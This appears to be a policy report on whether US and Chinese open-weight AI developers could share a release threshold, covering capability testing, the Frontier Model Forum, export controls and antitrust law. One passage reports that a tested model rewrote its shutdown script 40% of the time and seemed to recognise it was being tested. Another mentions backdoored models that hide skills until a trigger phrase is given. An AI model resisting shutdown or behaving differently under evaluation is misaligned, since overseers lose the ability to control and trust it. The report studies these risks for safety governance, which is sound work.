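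Results on refusals also depend heavily on how the tester asks. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that stated no purpose and required it to build an attack step by step. Both results can be right, and they suggest that a threshold should depend on what a model can do and give little credit for refusals.

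If developers train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, their scores reflect memory as well as skill. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but then rivals can't inspect them or reproduce the result. Moonshot's 81.0% score for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from an internal test, so nobody else can tell how it compares with a score on ExploitBench. Chinese companies would have the same problem with PortBench.

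A neutral organisation could hold questions contributed by both sides. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards, which would show that it had not changed them to favour anyone. This would work for hacking puzzles but not for weapons questions that are too dangerous ever to publish.

### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek has already paid an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to test the August version of its V4 Pro model (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance so that it would not depend on the outcome.

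The testers tested the model on hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. They ran it with and without DeepSeek's filters and compared it with the April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. They also checked whether the model had seen the test questions in training and read the logs for refusals and shortcuts that could distort its scores.

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. Under the policy that DeepSeek published a week later, such a model would be L1, the lowest tier, in every area. But L1 means only that a more dangerous model is already available, and Concordia AI had concerns about V4 Pro's misuse in hacking and biology. The model can help people find and exploit flaws, although it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the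 human baseline on some biology tests, and it might help people solve problems in laboratory work.

The model's safeguards were weaker than its capabilities alone would suggest. When testers adapted their attempts to bypass the safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's filters, which a downloaded copy lacks, improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI concludes that a model with fewer dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk in use.

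The 40% rate at which the model, without filters, rewrote its shutdown script would make a poor threshold. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested in two well-known tests of loss of control, including this one on resisting shutdown, so its behaviour there may differ in either direction from its behaviour in ordinary use.

Concordia AI tested the model only through the API, without access to its internals. API access is enough to compare capabilities, but not to find out what a user could achieve by retraining the weights. The assessment also appeared on 26 November, fifteen weeks after the date in the model's name. A developer would find it hard to wait that long for permission to publish when the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones.

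The terms of independence are a good model for a shared scheme, but they don't remove every conflict of interest. Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses. It also wrote its November guidance for open-weight developers with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models compared. DeepSeek was also a paying client, and a tester may want to be hired again. Paying the tester from a common fund and requiring it to publish whatever it finds would reduce that pressure.

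American developers might still hesitate to rely on Concordia AI because it is based in Beijing. But the European AI Office selected it as one of twenty organisations for a workshop on what outside evaluators should have to prove about their skills and independence. Its selection is a sign of respect for its work but does not amount to accreditation.

Chinese developers have stronger reasons to distrust CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* counted censorship among the faults of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and CAISI later gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score". A proposal published by Just Security would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" in American testing standards, alongside resistance to jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. According to the proposal, on present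 evidence no Chinese model would come close to passing. A threshold shared with Chinese companies would have to leave out tests of censorship and ideology, even if they are useful to American buyers.

### What a rival could check

Suppose Meta withholds a model because DeepSeek has promised to withhold any equally capable model. Until DeepSeek releases a model's weights, Meta can see only what DeepSeek chooses to report about it, which may be nothing. In late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it.

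Rivals can learn more about a model when its developer offers it through an API before publishing the weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its API on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July, a week after the public API opened and four days before Moonshot's deadline. So a pause of a few weeks between the API release and the weight release could give outsiders time for a useful test.

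The Kimi test also shows the limits of such a pause. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall ability on ExploitBench alone. The model failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks, which is strong evidence of a gap, but a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 41. Testers who use an API also can't retrain the weights or be sure that the developer will later publish the same model. The developer could remove that last doubt by giving them a fingerprint of the files in advance.

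Checking becomes much easier after release. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and dated its report 22 days after the release. To check its setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. Any competitor with enough hardware could do the same and also retrain the model. In this sense, an open-weight developer's compliance is easier to check than that of a closed developer, which can change its model at any time.

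By then it is too late to withhold the weights. A breach discovered after three weeks can damage the developer's reputation or free the others from their promises, but that threat deters a company only if it expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from publishing.

Tests after release can miss things too. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in a joint report in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer could in principle train a model to hide a skill until the user enters a certain phrase. Retraining might uncover such a skill, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the model has none.

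A model that stays private is the hardest to check, since rivals may not know that it exists, let alone why its developer held it back. This matters less for a release threshold, which covers only what a company publishes. It matters more for the next threshold, because the signatories would learn sooner that a dangerous capability is near if developers reported the models they had held back.

### A minimal common standard

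The developers would not have to merge their policies. Each could keep its own tiers, committees and additional risk areas, and accept a short common rule for hacking:

- **One fixed limit.** It names the tests, the number of attempts, the token budget and the success rate at which a developer must withhold the weights, with a margin for error.
- **Testing without protection.** Evaluators remove the service-level safeguards and retrain the model to hack, within a stated budget, before they measure it.
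- **An outside test before release.** An organisation that the developer does not choose by itself tests the model for a fixed number of days, using some questions that the developer has never seen.
- **A public result.** The developer publishes the score and its distance from the limit, and reports any model that it withheld under the rule.
- **A procedure for outsiders.** The signatories decide together how to respond when someone else publishes above the limit, and they review the limit itself on a set date.

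Developers should set the retraining budget as carefully as the score. Without a spending limit, a rival could spend millions of dollars making a published model more dangerous and then accuse its developer of a breach. The budget should reflect what a professional criminal group could afford.

As a rough example, the developers might withhold any model that completes The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts, or that runs its own code on at least ten of ExploitBench's 41 targets. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and ran its own code on none of the 41 targets. Two leading closed models completed The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts. The limit would have fallen between the open-weight and closed models of July 2026. By December, someone would have to test Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 before the parties settled on a figure, because a limit that a published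 model had already passed would do little good.

Rules for testers could build on existing work. A safety and security framework on METR's website (2025) has sections on the qualifications of evaluation teams, the resources they need, the choice of suitable tests and the use of independent evaluators. Government testers are also discussing common practice through an international network, which met in Seoul, according to a July 2026 post by UK AISI.

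A rule this narrow would leave biological weapons to the companies' separate policies for now. That is a serious omission, because a successful biological attack could kill far more people than most hacking could. The rule would still give the developers experience of outside testing and of seeing whether their competitors keep a promise. They would first have to find an organisation that American and Chinese companies both trust with the secret test questions and early access to their best models.

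## Why are no Chinese firms in the Frontier Model Forum, and could another body do the job?

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023, is the industry body closest to what a shared release threshold needs. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, according to the Forum's *Publications*.

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does Mistral. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed all six members for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), and his position makes the list good evidence. The text of the Forum's homepage in August named only the four founders, but this is more likely an omission than a sign that Amazon and Meta had left.

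Four of the twelve leading open-weight developers are members of the Forum: Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other eight are the American company Nvidia, the French company Mistral and six Chinese companies. Being Chinese therefore can't be the whole explanation for which companies are outside the Forum.

### What the Forum does

The Forum is an American trade association that does not lobby. Its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains. It identifies good safety practice, supports research and helps companies share information, mainly about weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

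Its most practical achievement is an agreement on sharing information, which all its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at helping to make weapons

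The last item could warn developers about a dangerous model before its public release. But the agreement is voluntary, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the companies most likely to release a similar model's weights, would not get the warning because they are not members.

By February 2026, members had exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, which it did not name. A Chinese company could in principle take part without joining the Forum.

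The Forum has also published a good deal on thresholds, including two briefs from 2025, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* in February and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* in May. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from June 2025, covers the subject most fully and describes how members generally use two thresholds in turn. A model reaches a capability threshold when it could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. The developer then asks whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough to deploy the model or train it further.

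Members agreed much less about what to compare a model with. Anthropic's initial assessment used a fixed baseline from 2023. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Meta also considered other frontier models at that time, which its April 2026 framework mostly does not do. The Forum warned of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one, as they did with developers A, B and C. It left the choice of baseline open, but thought that a company might be unable to keep to a fixed one unless the industry or an international standard supported it.

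So six American companies that meet regularly and work under the same national law had not agreed on a common baseline, let alone a common limit. Admitting Chinese members would not solve that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compared developers and jurisdictions including the United States, China and the EU, found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly.

### Do the admission rules keep Chinese companies out?

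The Frontier Model Forum's admission criteria do not mention nationality. In September 2024, its *Membership* required a company to be able to build or deploy frontier models, have a record of safety work, and commit to taking part in the Forum and funding it for at least three years.

The leading Chinese developers would easily pass the Forum's capability test. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, which is a much broader definition than the one in the Seoul commitments. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, so it should qualify with about nine months to spare.

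The safety criteria are harder to meet. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that its reviews can delay or stop a deployment, and that it supports research, including tests by third parties. As of December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, which was probably enough to rule them out.

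That reason is weaker now that Z.ai has delayed a release for testing and DeepSeek has paid for an outside assessment and written a release policy, though that policy has since disappeared, which would complicate an application. Still, the criteria require evidence of a process but no particular limit, so a company could meet them well before it accepted a shared release threshold.

The Forum's membership criteria would have made it hard for most Chinese developers to join before 2026, but there appears to be no public record that any applied or were turned away.

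### The Entity List and the Pentagon's list

American export controls are a documented obstacle for Z.ai. On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, and nine related companies on its Entity List because, according to the Federal Register notice (2025), they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. Getting off the list is harder than getting on, because the committee that runs it adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

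The list does not forbid a listed company to attend meetings or adopt safety rules. Export rules generally do not cover published information, so Z.ai can read the Forum's published reports. Private exchanges are riskier, because a working jailbreak or an unpublished method for testing hacking skill might count as controlled technology. An American company's lawyers would be reluctant to approve sending either to Z.ai. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law, which suggests that the Forum's members are unsure of the limits even without a Chinese company among them.

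Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at Seoul, and eight months later the United States added it to its entity list. MLex expected the decision to affect business confidence as well as cooperation (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025). Other Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that joining an international safety pledge would not protect them from American sanctions.

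DeepSeek has been close to the same position. An American interagency committee approved adding it to the Entity List in 2025, but by June 2026 the government had held off listing it and more than 100 other companies, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing (Miami Herald's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*). It had added nobody to the list for eight months, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). The government could list DeepSeek at any time, so the delay is a poor basis for a partnership.

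Alibaba and Tencent face a different problem because the US Defense Department added them to its list of "Chinese military companies" on 8 June 2026. The listing mainly affects Pentagon contracts and is not an export ban. China responded two weeks later with restrictions on 56 American entities, described in Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Forum membership would still be legal, but both steps make it politically awkward for the Chinese companies and for the American ones that would have to welcome them.

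### Sharing evidence about Chinese copying

The Forum's members also use it to defend themselves against distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which companies routinely do with their own models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a Forum brief from February 2026, is about outsiders who do it covertly, usually in breach of the provider's terms. They might ask a model to show its reasoning on thousands of hard problems, or to grade and correct another model's answers, and then train on the replies. Each of these requests can have an innocent purpose, so a company looking only at its own traffic may struggle to recognise an attack.

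The brief names no company or country. Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI also pointed to a memo in which it had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI's confirmation is strong evidence that the companies are sharing information, but how much they have shared is unknown.

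The accusations go beyond OpenAI. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that Anthropic has also identified DeepSeek as an attacker. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output. Some of the practices in such documents may be permitted, and evidence about Chinese organisations in general doesn't prove that any particular developer broke a rule. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China's government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

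Distillation raises a real safety concern. Meserole told Congress that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that when someone then publishes the weights, any criminal can use them. But the members also have a commercial motive. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

Probably the strongest reason for a Chinese developer to stay out of the Forum is that its members share information about threats, and they consider DeepSeek one of those threats. If DeepSeek joined and signed the sharing agreement, it would be entitled to expect that information. The other members would have to exclude it from part of the agreement or show it the evidence they had gathered about it. The distrust would also damage negotiations over a threshold for withholding weights, since American companies might see a request for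 details of a dangerous capability as an attempt to learn how to reproduce it.

### Have Chinese companies wanted to join?

The evidence that Chinese firms lack interest in joining is indirect. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments, which require less than Forum membership would. Three of the four signed the domestic commitments, so they may prefer a pledge that their own government supports.

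Some Chinese firms do join foreign organisations. In October 2026 Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open technical standards for AI agents and has 305 member organisations. Membership is useful to Ant because its products have to work with other companies' agents. The Frontier Model Forum would offer a Chinese developer less, because the Forum already publishes its reports and could not easily share much of its private information with a Chinese member.

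### Other organisations that could host a threshold

| Organisation | Who belongs | What it is for | Record on release thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Industry Alliance | Chinese companies and institutes | Coordinating China's AI industry, under ministry guidance | Safety commitments with no threshold for stopping |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese universities and research institutes | Representing China in international work on AI safety | No common limit for companies |
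| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | International cooperation on AI | None known |
| ISO and IEC joint committee on AI | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Technical standards | Standards for managing AI risk, but no capability limit |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Companies and other organisations from many countries | Making AI agents work together | None; outside its purpose |
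| Concordia AI | Not a membership body | Research, advice and testing | Co-wrote the red lines DeepSeek uses, and tested V4 Pro |

The AI Industry Alliance has the best access to the Chinese side. Five of the six leading open-weight developers have signed its commitments, and its ministry backing would reassure companies that fear getting ahead of official policy. That same backing makes American companies unlikely to give it their secret test questions. It could organise the Chinese side of an agreement, but probably not the whole agreement.

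Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' government safety institutes. It includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. These members give it expertise and a good connection to the government, and the association gives foreign institutes an obvious partner. But it has no authority over companies, and it has published much less testing of frontier models than the British or American institutes.

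China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested basing it in Shanghai. As an organisation of governments, it could give a rule diplomatic weight. But the United States would have to accept a Chinese initiative, and members would have many other subjects to argue about under a broad mandate that covers AI development and access. These problems make it a poor choice for a technical rule that a dozen companies need within months.

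International standards bodies have a legal advantage over private groups. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule so that export controls would not "impede the participation and leadership" of American companies in standards work (Federal Register, 2024). Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024) explains that the rule exempted certain technology and software from the controls when released to companies on the Entity List for standards work. If the exemption still applies, Z.ai could help write a public standard for testing models with much less legal risk than it would face in a private group. Secret test questions would fit the exemption less well, because standards work is usually meant to be published.

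However, an international standard usually takes around three years to develop, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. A standards body could define how to run a test, count attempts and report uncertainty, which change slowly. A smaller group would have to set the score at which developers withhold weights and revise it when necessary.

Concordia AI, which has already worked with DeepSeek and Z.ai, could do part of that work. American companies would probably want to choose a second evaluator. To prevent either evaluator from biasing the test alone, Concordia AI and METR, for example, could each write half the questions and run the whole test separately, and a result would count only if their findings agreed within a margin fixed in advance. Non-profits like these can establish whether a company has complied, but they can't force it to.

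None of these organisations has both the right members and the right mandate. The simplest solution may be a new group that handles only one narrow rule, which is roughly what DNA manufacturers did in 2009.

### How competing DNA makers agreed on a screening rule

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, which could help someone build a dangerous virus without a sample of it. In 2009 the companies disagreed about how to prevent this. Some wanted human experts to examine any suspicious order, while two large firms proposed a cheaper automatic check against a fixed list. After criticism from scientists and competitors, those two firms accepted expert review and joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium that November.

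GenScript, one of the five founders, had its headquarters in New Jersey and its main production in Nanjing. BGI, a genomics company based in Shenzhen, joined later and appears to have remained a member even after the United States put some BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List. Export controls therefore need not stop Chinese and American companies from following the same safety rule, at least when the rule is public.

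Under the 2017 version of the consortium's Harmonized Screening Protocol, a member follows these steps:

1. It compares the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and with large public collections of known sequences.
2. It translates the DNA into protein in all six possible ways and compares those too, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.
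3. Experts review any worrying match and decide whether the sequence is really dangerous or merely resembles a harmless relative.
4. It checks who the customer is, and supplies a regulated sequence only to a legitimate user with a suitable purpose.
5. It keeps records for at least eight years and reports suspicious orders to the authorities.

The threshold comes mainly from lists that governments had already drawn up, such as the American list of "select agents" and the list kept by the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. The companies therefore did not have to decide for themselves which organisms were dangerous. China is not in the Australia Group, but companies operating there could still use the group's list, because they had to agree only on the organisms, not with the politics of the countries that listed them.

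The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which leaves about 20% outside. That 20% matters more than it seems. If an attacker tried three suppliers at random, and a fifth of suppliers did not screen, the chance of finding at least one of those would be:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

A careful attacker would look for a supplier outside the consortium. These suppliers also don't pay for experts, so they can charge less than members. A voluntary rule therefore puts responsible companies at a disadvantage, which grows as DNA gets cheaper.

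Governments stepped in gradually. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Under a White House framework of April 2024, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. That would make screening, which had been a cost to suppliers, a requirement for selling to a large part of the market. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published guidance in 2024, and the European Commission later proposed legal duties.

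A test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed why officials were worried. They disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The result means that a company could follow a common protocol honestly and still miss a determined attacker, and that nobody had been checking systematically. It does not mean that ordinary screening catches nothing, because the fragments were deliberately disguised.

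### Where the comparison with model weights fails

The DNA makers' agreement is encouraging because rivals with operations in both countries set up a narrow safety rule without a treaty and kept it going for well over a decade. Open-weight developers would find most other aspects of such an agreement harder.

Developers have no equivalent of the pathogen lists. It is usually clear whether a sequence closely matches a listed virus, though experts must judge some difficult cases, whereas a model's score depends heavily on how the tester runs the test. Governments also revise pathogen lists slowly, and a virus such as smallpox is just as dangerous if another company already sells it. Developers would have to write their list themselves and keep it current while the best models changed every few months.

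Compliance would also require a developer of open-weight models to give up much more than a DNA maker does. A DNA maker loses an occasional order, and can often fill even a worrying one after checking that the customer is a legitimate laboratory. A developer of open-weight models has no customer to check when someone downloads the weights, so it would have to withhold the whole model from everyone, including the hospitals and security teams that would have used it well.

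Finally, partial membership would help less with open-weight models than it does with DNA synthesis. Each DNA company that screens orders removes one source of supply, and an attacker who finds a careless supplier receives only one parcel and still has to build the virus. A developer that publishes weights above the limit supplies everyone at once, so a consortium covering 80% of capable open-weight developers would achieve much less than 80% of the benefit. It could start with the few companies near the limit, but it would need almost all of them, and several are Chinese companies that don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

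## Would an agreement to withhold weights break competition law?

Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, restricts what rival companies may agree about the products they sell. A shared release threshold would be such an agreement, because competing developers would promise each other not to release the weights of certain models. Their purpose would be safety, but companies have used safety as a cover for restricting competition before, and courts are wary of that justification.

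The agreement could also make its members money, even if all of them were sincerely worried about hacking. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can host the model and charge less than the developer's API does. If the developer withholds the weights, customers have to buy access from the developer, and its rivals face one fewer free alternative to their paid models.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

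The main American law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two main tests they use.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". Price-fixing is the classic example, and agreements to limit output are another. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", usually in three steps:

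1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

A plaintiff would describe a shared release threshold as a plain limit on output. The developers would reply that they had restricted only one way of distributing a model, since they could still sell access to it through an API, publish a weaker version and compete on price.

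They could also point out that courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement automatically. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because sports teams need some common rules to have a product at all. The NCAA still lost. AI developers would find that argument harder to make because they already sell models without a common threshold. They have a reasonable case for the rule of reason, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on it.

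### When engineers argued that competition was dangerous

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not argue that competition was harmful in their industry.

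Developers who said that competing to publish weights had become too dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to them because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the society lost its case even though a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

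The developers would do better to emphasise how narrow their rule was. The engineers suppressed price competition on every project, safe or unsafe, whereas a release threshold would leave companies free to compete below a stated level of danger. The Court also accepted that some professional rules help a market work, and developers could try to present a threshold as one of these, which in practice means presenting it as a product standard.

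### Why standards get gentler treatment

Competitors often agree on technical standards, such as those for electrical wiring. A standard limits what companies sell, because it labels some products unacceptable. But it can also make products safer and easier to compare, so courts usually apply the rule of reason if the process for writing it was fair.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is an example of an unfair process. A private association that writes America's model electrical code was considering allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel conduit makers, who stood to lose sales, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied and left the plastic conduit maker's verdict in place.

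Anthropic, which sells only closed models, would similarly gain customers if strict limits kept its open-weight competitors from publishing weights. If closed developers outvoted Moonshot and Mistral on such a limit, those two companies could make the same complaint as the plastic conduit maker. This is another reason not to write the rule inside the Frontier Model Forum, since neither of them is a member.

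In 2004, Congress extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 to give standards bodies some protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the government can also limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the 2004 amendment protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it. The act also covers joint research ventures, but it excludes agreements that restrict how their members distribute a product, as a release threshold would.

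### Four designs, from least to most exposed

The legal risk depends mainly on how much the companies promise each other. Felstead concluded this from examining Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal for coordinated pauses, in which developers stop work on similar models whenever one model fails a safety test. A release threshold is somewhat easier to defend than a pause, because it restricts only the model that failed.

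| Design | Do the companies agree to restrict releases? | Exposure under Section 1 | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | No | Low | Exchanging prices, launch dates or product plans |
| Separate policies that happen to match | No, if each decides alone | Low | Private talks beforehand, or promises that depend on rivals |
| Voluntary standard | Not if each remains free to ignore it | Moderate | A duty to comply, or a process that some competitors control |
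| Promising each other not to release | Yes | High | Terms that go beyond the safety risk |

Developers could probably agree, without much legal risk, on how to test a model's hacking ability, including the number of attempts and the token budget. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Testing unreleased models is more sensitive, because access to one can reveal when a rival will launch and what it will offer. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing an article in Lawfare, suggests that antitrust worries may deter companies from testing each other's unreleased systems.

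Matching policies are legal if the companies adopt them independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone cannot support a claim of conspiracy. Tencent could therefore read DeepSeek's conditions for withholding weights and copy them. California's SB 53 could make such policies enforceable against large developers.

A company takes more legal risk by saying it will withhold weights only if its rivals do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust regulator, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis had used an investor call to tell its competitor the terms on which it would stop competing on price. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, even though the competitor had not accepted. A conditional promise to withhold weights is similar in form, although the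 motive for making it is better.

An open and balanced group could publish the test and the limit as a voluntary standard, and each developer could decide alone whether to use them. A developer could also hire an outside tester and promise the tester to withhold the weights of any model that failed. These separate contracts help avoid an agreement between competitors, but not if each company signs on condition that the others do. Toys "R" Us persuaded several toymakers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each wanted assurance that its competitors would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toymakers had in effect agreed with each other.

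If developers bound themselves to the fixed limit in the common hacking rule outlined earlier, the rule would be a mutual promise, the design most exposed to a competition law challenge. Its riskiest part would be the procedure for outsiders, because the signatories would decide together when they could all start publishing more capable models. Felstead notes that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help to prove an illegal agreement. The same is true of a release threshold, so the designs with the least legal risk also give each developer the least assurance that the others will comply.

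### What losing would cost

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Suppose customers buy 200 trillion tokens of API access to a withheld model, and independent hosts would have charged them $0.50 less per million tokens. The damages would be:

200 million × $0.50 × 3 = $300 million

The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the developer would otherwise have published the weights. If they won, they could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies in the agreement, and under federal law that company could not make the others pay a share. State attorneys general can sue as well. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation could deter companies even from an agreement they would eventually defend successfully.

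### The subscribers' suit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

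The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described how competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

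The suit tests how little coordination could count as an agreement, though it does not concern open weights. The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements, and some of what the executives supported was government action. Courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers. These are serious obstacles, but a future plaintiff who had a detailed written promise to withhold weights would not need to prove an agreement from public statements.

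The case has shown that customers are willing to sue within a week, but it has not yet clarified the law. By early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported a ruling or settlement.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in the essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. By 15 September, OpenAI was saying it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

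The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Companies can share test methods without a waiver, but a joint promise to hold back products is much riskier without one. Even a waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would not fully protect them, because only Congress could stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

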